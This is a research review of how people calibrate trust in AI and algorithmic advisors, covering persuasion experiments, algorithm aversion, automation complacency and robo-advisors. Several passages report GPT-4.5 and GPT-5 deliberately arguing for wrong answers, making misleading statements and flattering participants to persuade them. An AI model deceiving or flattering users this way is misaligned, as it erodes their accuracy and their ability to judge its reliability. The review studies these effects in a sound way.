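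Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell a good AI advisor from a bad one without seeing the right answers. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether all the planets would fit between the Earth and the Moon. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

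In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. It established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure of reliance was how often participants ended up choosing the AI's answer in that conversation.

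In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The difference between the always-right and always-wrong groups was statistically significant, but the differences between each of them and the middle group could have been due to chance.

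Following an AI that has just been wrong four times out of four may be reasonable. Participants had been unsure about the final question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. Four errors also leave the AI's accuracy uncertain. A user who starts with an estimate of 0.70 and a prior strength of 10 should lower it to 0.50, not to zero. Because the AI argued for the right answer in about half of the final conversations, following it reduced participants' accuracy on the final question only slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

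The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the right answers. The three AIs now persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants, so a good record gave no advantage, even though participants had some sense of the difference in accuracy. On a seven-point scale of how often the AI had said something incorrect, they gave the one that was always right an average of 3.0 and the one that was always wrong 4.0.

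The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to see the right answers or not, which ruled out the possibility that the first two had simply recruited different kinds of people. It also made persuasion harder. The final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had conversations, while the rest saw only a hint, a single line stating the AI's answer without any argument. This table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

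| Format and earlier record | Right answers shown | Right answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right, but the difference could be chance. (The paper's abstract quotes the four conversation figures, which come from this experiment's final conversations and are not averages across all four experiments.)

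Feedback protected people from the bad advisor, but it also seems to have made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong. Two thirds of those who had seen the AI succeed four times gave up a correct answer when it advised a wrong one. Deferring to the AI was not necessarily a bad policy, although the researchers had picked a question on which that policy would fail. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they often had good reason to distrust their own certainty.

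Conversations persuaded 42% of participants overall, and hints persuaded 17%. When participants saw the right answers, a better track record made both more persuasive, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the effect. People may therefore learn how often an AI's answers are right in much the same way whether or not it talks to them, even though conversation is more persuasive overall.

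### Human advisors

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors. It used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, and American adults recruited online instead of students. Some participants played the advisor and argued for assigned answers, as the AI did. The 263 people receiving advice all saw the right answers, and their advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract's overall figures, 83% for AI and 65% for humans, cover all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, so they aren't comparable with the final-conversation results.

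Human advisors may have gained little from a good record because they explained their answers badly. When arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity." Participants could see that such an advisor had been right without concluding that the advisor knew much. Asking a knowledgeable colleague is different, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people prefer AI to human experts.

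Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with, which left little room for improvement. The rise to 90% after a perfect record was not statistically significant. But the AI argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the final ones. A later comparison that accounted for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may have helped more than the conclusion implies.

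The finding that a track record has no effect without feedback is firmer because it appeared in two experiments. But both experiments used GPT-4.5 and students at one university, and neither rewarded accuracy. Nobody tested GPT-5 or the online adults without feedback. The AI was also instructed to give wrong answers, and it kept defending them in nearly every conversation. A model that is wrong by accident might show more uncertainty or correct itself when challenged.

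### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

When people can't tell whether an AI was right, they can still see whether it agreed with them. Lu and Yin tested whether people judge an AI by that agreement. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones where most people feel sure of their prediction. Each worker had one of three AIs, which matched the popular prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time, but the workers never learned this.

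The AIs then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. Workers whose AI had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than those whose AI had agreed least, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also rated their AI as more accurate and competent.

Suppose a user feels certain about ten points of tax law but is wrong about four of them. One AI is right about all ten, so it agrees with the user on six. Another shares the user's four mistakes and agrees on all ten. Judging by agreement, the user rates the first AI at 60% and the second at 100%, although their true accuracies are 100% and 60%. The user then drops the better advisor and feels that the evidence supported the change.

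In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy then significantly affected reliance, but the AI's agreement with the workers did not. Even a single overall accuracy figure can therefore replace agreement as a guide.

A third experiment suggests that people who doubt their own knowledge are less able to use disagreement as a warning. When workers had mostly agreed with the AI on cases they felt unsure about, they did not rely on it any less after it contradicted them on cases they felt sure about. This result is more tentative because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the workers to make the groups comparable.

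### When people detect good advice without feedback

Agreement is nevertheless a reasonable guide if the user is usually right and the advisor makes different mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the user's accuracy and b is the advisor's. The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, but a 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement.

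This makes learning from agreement slow. By the approximation used earlier, a user needs about 80 cases per advisor to detect the difference between two advisors when outcomes are known, and about 600 when the user sees only whether each advisor agrees with them. A user who is right only half the time will agree with every advisor half the time, so agreement can't show them which advisor is better.

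A user can judge an advisor faster by counting only the questions they feel sure about. If the user is right on 95% of those, the agreement rates become 77% and 59%, and about 100 cases are enough. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something similar, giving agreement and disagreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer.

Their first experiment supports the idea that people can learn which advisors are more accurate without feedback. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four simulated people with recorded voices and photographs. Each advisor was right 80% or 60% of the time and appeared 100 times. Even among the 23 participants who got no feedback, the more accurate advisors had more influence.

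In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung made some advisors share the participants' mistakes. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants on 80% of trials, slightly more often when the participants were wrong than when they were right. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, not on how accurate it was. How much the advice changed their minds depended on both, but more on agreement.

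The same problem affects which advisor people choose. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) had people work with two simulated advisors and then choose between them. In the dots task, after 60 trials with each advisor and no feedback, participants chose an advisor with 80% accuracy over one with 60% accuracy 57% of the time. With questions about historical dates and only 15 trials per advisor, they showed no reliable preference for the more accurate advisor without feedback, but chose it 67% of the time with feedback.

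Other participants chose between an accurate advisor and one whose date estimates stayed close to their own. They picked the accurate advisor 83% of the time when they received feedback. Without feedback, their choices split almost evenly, though some individuals always picked the same advisor.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) also studied how advisors gain reputations. According to Jones and colleagues, their participants estimated the years of historical events and could adapt to the quality of advice without feedback. Numerical advice reveals more about its quality than a choice between two answers does. Someone who doesn't know when the US Constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is a terrible guess and that 1778 is a fairly good one.

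Several differences could explain why the students talking to GPT-4.5 did so much worse. They judged it on four conversations, not 60 or 100 trials, and saw only two possible answers to each question. They also couldn't judge the AI by how often it agreed with them. Students had been confidently right on two of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other two, so an AI that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice. People who know a subject well and use the same AI for months may notice more.

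### Fluency, expressed confidence and flattery

Users also judge advice by how confident it sounds. In the first dots experiment, advice that began or ended with "I'm sure" had more influence than advice with "I think", whether or not participants received feedback. This is sensible when an advisor's confident advice is more accurate. But some of the simulated advisors were no more accurate when they sounded sure, and Pescetelli and Yeung found no clear evidence that participants without feedback discounted those advisors' confident statements more.

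The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisors, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. But GPT-5 also had more knowledge, so its advantage can't be attributed to style alone. The comparison between conversations and hints has the same weakness, because conversations contained reasons as well as fluent prose.

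The AI's reasons sometimes helped people reject bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who were not shown the right answers, it persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and of false answers 48% of the time. Hints did not show this advantage for true answers. Yet students who had resisted several false arguments relied on the AI just as much in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

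An implausible answer may also do little damage by itself to an advisor's reputation. In the color-estimation experiment by Love and colleagues, a previously reliable machine suddenly gave advice far from what participants would have expected. Before participants saw feedback on this advice, the average weight of advice fell only from 0.59 to 0.50.

Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the most consistently linked to persuasion. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high (for example, an 85% chance instead of 70%). The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the link may partly reflect which participants were already easier to persuade. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading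 statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

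## How reliance moves after a run of successes and after a visible error

People who can check an AI's answers don't have to judge it by how confident or flattering it sounds. But checking takes effort, and a run of right answers gives people a reason to check less, which can lead to automation complacency.

It is sensible to check an AI's work somewhat less after a run of successes. Suppose an accountant uses an AI to sort invoices and starts with an estimated error rate of 10%, based on the equivalent of one error in ten past cases. Checking an invoice takes a minute, and a missed error wastes an hour. After n right answers in a row, the estimated error rate is 1/(10 + n). Checking every invoice saves time on average until the estimate falls to one in 60, which takes 50 right answers.

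After that, the accountant should check fewer invoices but not stop checking. Without checks, they would have no way to notice that an update had made the AI worse. If they check one invoice in ten and the AI begins to get half of them wrong, they will miss nine errors, on average, before catching one.

### Missing the first failure

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic demonstration of complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation manually kept a marker on target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. The system caught a constant 87.5% or 56% of the faults for some participants, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

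People using automation with constant reliability noticed only 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for people using automation whose reliability alternated. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people did it well with either kind. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks to do, as most people who use AI at work do.

The automation in the earlier study failed often. In a 1996 follow-up, Molloy and Parasuraman had it fail just once in half an hour. Participants who were also busy with other tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

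Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw the same opening run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the run and how much from seeing a suggestion at all.

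Warnings to be cautious don't necessarily improve how people use AI advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort images into two categories, first alone and on a later day with advice from a simulated AI. Half were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They accepted 77% of the advice, and people without the warning accepted 78%. When the advice contradicted a participant's answer from the first day, participants in both groups switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. So people used some judgment about which advice to take, but the warning did not improve it.

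### Streaks and the hot hand

A streak can also persuade people that a predictor has skill when it has none. In an experiment that Nattavudh Powdthavee and Yohanes Riyanto published in 2015, students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five tosses of a fair coin. Each student had numbered envelopes containing predictions of the tosses. Before each toss, they could pay to open the matching envelope, or bet without it and see the prediction for free afterwards.

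The predictions were no better than guesses, so about half of the students saw a correct one on the first toss and about one in 16 saw four in a row. Students who had seen only correct predictions were more likely to pay for the next one, even though they knew they were betting on coin tosses.

Four correct predictions are only slight evidence of clairvoyance. They are 16 times as likely from a perfect clairvoyant as from someone guessing, so a student who initially put the chance of clairvoyance at 0.1% should now put it at about 1.6%. Following the next prediction would then raise the student's chance of winning the bet from 50% to 50.8%, so the prediction is worth buying only if it is cheap and the bet is large.

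The hot-hand belief, named for basketball players on a scoring streak, is that a run of successes makes another success more likely. The opposite belief, that a run is due to end, is the gambler's fallacy. People can hold both at once. In a 2004 study by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer, participants betting on a roulette-style game expected runs of one color to end, but grew more confident in their own predictions after a run of correct ones. People seem to expect a streak to continue when they credit it to skill and to end when they credit it to a mechanical process. They could see an AI's successes either way, so they might expect a run of them to continue or to end.

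Users are partly justified in expecting an AI advisor's streak to continue, because advisors differ in accuracy. A user who initially estimates an advisor's accuracy at 0.70, with a prior worth ten observations, should raise the estimate to 0.85 after seeing ten right answers in a row. Hot-hand reasoning goes further and assumes the advisor is temporarily more accurate than usual. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, the same ten answers would raise the estimate above 0.999, and the user would see no reason to check the eleventh.

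### Aversion after a visible error

The best-known evidence about errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, people used eight facts about each business student, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

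The experimenters assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

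People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Seeing their own results did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts, although their errors were larger than the model's. This preference cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

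The size of the effect varied a lot. The published test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts lowered the share of people choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first experiment, but by only about 15 points in two experiments where people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The drop was about 25 points when people again forecast student performance but chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own.

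The model's quality may explain some of this variation. Its forecasts for the business students were off by about 23 percentiles on average. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, guessing the 50th for everyone would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 25. The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", so people who saw its results were right to be disappointed. People were less inclined to abandon the model in the airline task, where it was off by about four ranks, compared with 12.5 for always guessing the middle.

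Losing confidence in the first model was therefore reasonable. Choosing the human instead was a mistake, because the human forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, which is worse than guessing the middle every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, seeing the model's results lowered participants' confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49. Seeing their own results lowered their confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

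When the human was a stranger, confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 and confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79. These drops were more similar in size, and this time both were statistically significant. So some of the apparent harshness towards algorithms is leniency towards oneself. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results, so confidence doesn't explain the whole effect.

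### Appreciation before any error

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, and chose it more often. The experiments therefore don't show that people dislike advice from algorithms in general, which is what the term is often taken to mean.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested the starting preference directly by giving all participants the same advice but telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight of advice in three experiments with the judge-advisor design.

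| Task | Advice labeled as an algorithm's | Advice labeled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's position in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who could pick their advisor chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating task. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight, but people gave the algorithm's advice 11 points more.

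The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between it and their own estimate, which again points to overconfidence. It also weakened among professional forecasters. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Participants in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the two sets of results are compatible. Many people start with a favorable view of algorithms and lose it after seeing them fail. Performance chasers would be expected to react this way, but so would people who had expected too much and are now correcting their expectations.

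An unbiased user can lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after an error, because they expected more of the algorithm. Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 90% of the time and a colleague 60% of the time, and gives each belief the weight of 10 past observations. One error each should lower the AI's estimate by about 8 points, to 82%, and the colleague's by about 5, to 55%. The user is therefore right to lose more confidence in the AI, but would be wrong to switch to the colleague, because the AI's estimated accuracy is still higher.

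### Which errors do the most damage

An early error and a late one are equally good evidence of an AI's accuracy if the AI hasn't changed. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether people treat them that way. They showed 364 Americans and others recruited online 14 images that a simulated AI had checked for either military security risks or harmful social media content. Some people saw no errors. The rest saw one error, a harmless image flagged as dangerous, which came first, last or at a random point. An earlier group of 117 people had sorted the possible errors into severe and mild.

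Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Average trust was slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). The error's severity mattered more when it came last. Average trust was 2.72 after a severe final error and 3.35 after a mild one.

Most of the effect came from the military scenario, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media scenario, the drop was 0.55 points, which could have been chance. One participant explained that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Reacting more to severe errors makes sense, because an advisor's value depends on how much harm its mistakes do as well as how often it makes them.

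The evidence about timing is weaker. Freel and colleagues do not list the most direct comparison, between a severe error at the end and the same error at the start, among their statistically significant results. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Participants also rated their trust immediately after the last image, so nobody knows whether the effect of a late error would have lasted until the next day. Earlier studies with robots, which Freel and colleagues review, have produced conflicting results on whether early or late errors do more harm.

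Freel and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the effects of late errors by arranging for a demonstration to end well. A buyer can guard against this by counting successes and errors over the whole demonstration, since their order doesn't change the totals.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggested that how easy a task looks may matter less than people expect. Errors on easy tasks may have lowered bids more than errors on hard ones among people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI, who may have less reason to expect odd failures. That finding needs a new test because it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

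An error also has to be noticeable to affect reliance. Later experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that a blatant mistake drives people away more than an equally wrong but subtler one, and that people react similarly when another person makes a blatant mistake. An advisor that makes a few absurd errors could therefore lose users to one that makes more errors that seem plausible.

### Is one error weighted too heavily?

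Psychologists have long described trust as easy to lose and hard to gain, a pattern known as the asymmetry principle. It sounds like a bias, but Beta-Bernoulli updating produces it too. Under that formula, the number of successes needed to cancel out one error is

successes needed = p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimate before the error. A user who rates an advisor at 50% needs one success to get back to where they were, whatever the strength of their prior. At 90% they need nine, and at 99% they need 99. The better an advisor's reputation, the longer an error takes to repair.

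People overreact to an error only if they let it outweigh more successes than the formula allows. Few experiments have measured whether they do. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their ratings only slightly more often after errors than after equally surprising successes.

A long clean record also makes a single error less important. Suppose a user starts at 0.90 with a prior strength of 10 and then sees 50 right answers in a row. The estimate rises to 0.98, and one error lowers it by less than 2 points, although a full recovery would take 59 more successes. A user who abandons the advisor at this point needs some other justification, such as an unusually costly error or a sign that the system has changed.

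In an image experiment by Peters and Scharlau, a simulated AI was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, before returning to 90% for the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times.

The paper has caused confusion because its abstract states that trust rose after the AI got worse, while its results, discussion and conclusion all report that trust fell. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Peters repeated that trust fell. The release adds that trust did not return to its original level when the AI recovered. Some doubt remains because the signs in the paper's regression tables, taken literally, match the abstract, but a mistake in the abstract is the more likely explanation.

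Peters and Scharlau interpret the lack of recovery as an example of the asymmetry principle. An unbiased user would also show roughly this pattern. This table gives the expected estimates of two hypothetical users who see every outcome and start at 0.90. One uses the Beta-Bernoulli formula with a prior strength of 10, and the other uses the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, which gives recent results the most weight.

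| Time of rating | AI's accuracy in latest block | All results count equally | Recent results count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 2 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After block 4 | 75% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| After block 6 | 45% | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| After block 8 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| After block 9 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

According to the paper's discussion, participants' trust changed little at the second rating, fell at the third and then stayed down. This resembles the user who counts all results equally. Someone who judged the AI mainly by its recent performance would have lost trust sooner and regained it completely. The comparison is rough, because participants may not have known which advice was right, and a user who suspected that the AI had been faulty and then repaired would have good reason to regain trust faster.

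Participants apparently went back to using the AI after the bad blocks, even though they said they trusted it less. Their accuracy, adjusted for any bias towards one category, was equivalent to roughly 84% before the bad blocks, 75% during them and 84% afterwards, compared with about 68% on the first day without advice. Their own ratings of how much they used the AI also returned to the original level. Going back to it was a good decision if the AI was again right 90% of the time.

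### Repairing trust after an error

People may forgive an error more readily if they think the advisor will learn from it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this aversion.

If people learned from their errors and algorithms didn't, it would make sense to treat them differently. An error that a person has learned from is weaker evidence of how they will perform, just as a fund's bad returns are weaker evidence once it has replaced its manager. But people often have this backwards. A colleague may repeat the same mistake for years, while a company may fix an AI's error for every user in its next update. A chatbot that apologizes and promises to do better, however, may not have changed at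 all. Users can check whether an error has been fixed by giving the AI similar cases again.

Letting users modify an algorithm's forecasts may also keep them from rejecting a good algorithm, which could make them more accurate overall. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The benefit shrinks if users who are less accurate than the algorithm make large changes.

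Repair is more complicated when a human and an AI give advice together. In the three versions of Kim and colleagues' course-planning experiment, the human advisor worked alone, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged problems automatically.

A mistake lowered trust in the advisor, even though the final schedule was always valid. Participants who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than those who saw it find nothing wrong. The drop in trust in the advisor looked smallest when the AI monitored automatically and largest when there was no AI, but the differences could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows both that the process can recover from mistakes and that the advisor made one.

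Someone who already expected the AI to work should hardly change their opinion after seeing it succeed once, which may explain why people didn't reward it. The versions of the experiment that included an AI also had 109 people, too few to rule out a modest gain. The AI never made a mistake, so the results don't show whether people would have blamed it as much as they blamed the advisor.

A later success may repair some of the damage from a visible error. Kim and colleagues cite work by Han and Ko (2025) on AI-assisted advice, in which noticeable errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it.

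When Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisors, a mixed record reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than the humans', but the AI was still at least as persuasive. When an AI loses more trust than a person after the same error, the reason may be that people trusted the AI more to begin with.

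## What investors do when an automated advisor gains or loses money

A robo-advisor is software that recommends investments or makes them on a client's behalf. Most begin with a questionnaire about the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. The software then assigns a mix of investments, often the same one for everyone with similar answers, and trades from time to time to keep the portfolio close to that mix. Hybrid services add a human advisor. According to Brookings, companies do this to attract people who don't trust an algorithm enough to rely on it alone.

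Robo-advisors allow a fairly direct test of whether people chase performance when the advisor is automated. Clients see how much money it makes or loses, they can usually turn it off, and the company records when they do.

### Lenders who reacted to defaults

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a large peer-to-peer lending platform, where individuals lend to other individuals and bear the loss if a borrower doesn't repay. In April 2015 the platform launched a free robo-advisor. It used machine learning to estimate each loan's risk of default, then funded loans that matched the lender's chosen level of risk. Lenders could turn it on or off at any time.

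The company supplied the complete lending histories of 4,374 randomly chosen lenders from January 2015 to June 2016. They had lent an average of 138,555 yuan each, and 63% used the robo-advisor at least once.

Lenders who had seen more defaults on loans they chose themselves were less likely to try the robo-advisor. Among about 1,000 people who lent both before and after its launch, those with twice as many past defaults had roughly 30% lower odds of trying it in the first month. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain this. A lender's eventual number of defaults is a better measure of skill, because some loans defaulted only after the launch, but it made no measurable difference once Ge and colleagues accounted for the defaults the lender had already seen. Visible defaults may have made all lending on the platform look risky, whether the lender or the robo-advisor picked the loans.

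The researchers measured reliance after the launch as the share of each lender's new loans that the robo-advisor picked each month. They compared this share with the robo-advisor's results for that lender in the previous month. They also compared each lender with the same person in other months, and removed the effects of changes that affected all lenders at once.

Lenders used the robo-advisor less after a month with more defaults on the loans it had picked, and more after defaults on loans they had picked themselves. The robo-advisor's return in the previous month had no measurable effect, although the platform's monthly report showed it alongside the number of defaults. Defaults from two months earlier had no measurable effect either.

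The average response was small. Twice as many defaults lowered the robo-advisor's share of new loans by about 1 percentage point, and ten times as many lowered it by about 3. (The paper reports that 1% more defaults lowered use by 1.4%, but this misinterprets a coefficient on a logarithm.) As with the weight of advice, the average could be small because a few people turned the robo-advisor off completely and many did nothing.

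The number of defaults is also a poor measure of the robo-advisor's skill. Four defaults among 100 loans is a better result than two among 20, but the platform didn't report the default rate. A loan that defaults in June may have been made in January, so June's defaults are weak evidence of how well the robo-advisor is choosing loans now.

### What the adjustments cost

Ge and colleagues then found that lenders who changed their use of the robo-advisor more from month to month earned lower returns. This held after controlling for each lender's average use, the kinds of loans and personal characteristics such as age.

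In an extreme case, a lender who alternated between using only the robo-advisor one month and not using it at all the next would earn about 0.05 percentage points a month less than a lender with steady use, according to one estimate. That is 0.6 points a year. The average lender earned about 1% a month. In the researchers' own, milder example, a 10% increase in the variability of use cost an average lender about 235 yuan a year on more than 350,000 yuan of loans, which is less than 0.1%.

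Lenders who often adjust their use of the advisor may differ in other ways from those who rarely do. To account for this, Ge and colleagues took the fifth of lenders who adjusted most and the fifth who adjusted least, and kept only those with similar loans, average use and characteristics. Among these 134 lenders, completed loans returned about 4.2% for the frequent adjusters and 4.9% for the steady users. The two groups still differed in experience. The gap was 1.2 percentage points in a stricter comparison of 59 lenders that removed this difference, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

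A second method, a causal forest, used many decision trees to group similar lenders and compared returns within each group. Adjusting use of the automated advisor was again associated with lower returns. The shortfall seemed about the same for lenders who mostly increased their use and those who mostly reduced it.

These methods don't rule out that poor returns caused the adjustments. Suppose two lenders are equally skilled, but one has an unlucky run of defaults. That lender earns less and, because lenders react to defaults, adjusts more. Matching the two on age and experience wouldn't remove the problem, because the returns and the adjustments come from the same period. A stronger test would compare adjustments in one period with returns on loans made in the next.

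Lenders who used the robo-advisor more on average earned lower returns. In INFORMS's *New Research Analyzes Investor Reaction to Robo-advisors* (2021), Zheng says users lost more because they reacted too strongly to recent performance. But by the earlier rule for the cost of switching, turning the robo-advisor off should have cost them little if its loans were no better than the ones they picked themselves. The study gives good evidence that lenders reacted, but weaker evidence that reacting caused the losses.

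### An algorithm against a human fund manager

The finance researchers Germann and Merkle tested whether people react to recent results from any advisor or are especially quick to leave an algorithm. They ran a laboratory experiment with 114 students at the University of Mannheim. In each of 12 sessions, the student who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others were investors, who chose between this manager and an algorithm.

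In each round, the manager and the algorithm had to choose between a bond that always paid €3 and a stock that paid either €5 or €1. The stock was either good, with a 70% chance of paying €5, or bad, with a 30% chance. Its type was hidden but stayed the same for each block of six rounds, so they could learn about it from the payoffs. The algorithm updated its estimate by Bayes' rule. Investors watched every decision and could switch between the manager and the algorithm after each of the ten blocks. They saw many errors, because even someone who knew the stock's type would make the less profitable choice in 30% of rounds.

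When the fees were equal, 56% of investors chose the algorithm at the start. The share fell to 44% about halfway through and rose to 63% by the end. The algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more per block, or about 3% of a typical payoff.

Investors were no more likely to leave the algorithm after it made an error than to leave the human after a human error. Each extra euro in the algorithm's total earnings made investors about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it, and each extra euro in the human's total made them less likely to by about the same amount. Investors reacted somewhat more strongly when the algorithm was behind than when it was ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance.

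However, investors chased the performance of both. An ideal learner would switch only when the other option overtook the current one in total earnings, which happened 109 times. Investors switched 203 times, yet took only 57% of the opportunities to switch at the right moment.

When the manager or the algorithm beat the other in a block, luck was the main reason 65% of the time. Investors had the same information as both, so they could have judged the decisions themselves. Instead, their choices followed the part of the results that came from luck and showed no clear response to the part that came from skill. This cost them little because the two options were nearly equal.

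Fees affected investors' choices more than past results did. When one option cost €1 more than the other, only about one in seven investors initially preferred the more expensive one. This makes sense because a fee is certain, but a lead in past earnings may not last.

The result differs from those of Dietvorst and colleagues, perhaps because participants in most of their experiments chose between an algorithm and their own judgment. Germann and Merkle's investors could not invest for themselves, and they saw the human make mistakes too. They were also young and mostly studied business or economics, so other investors might be less comfortable with an algorithm.

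Later experiments suggest that AI advice can keep its appeal even when interim results distract people from its quality. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, gave 1,176 participants investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, though seeing interim results weakened this preference. When people could choose their advisor before seeing any recommendations, most picked the professional, so their stated choice was again a poor predictor of whose advice they would follow.

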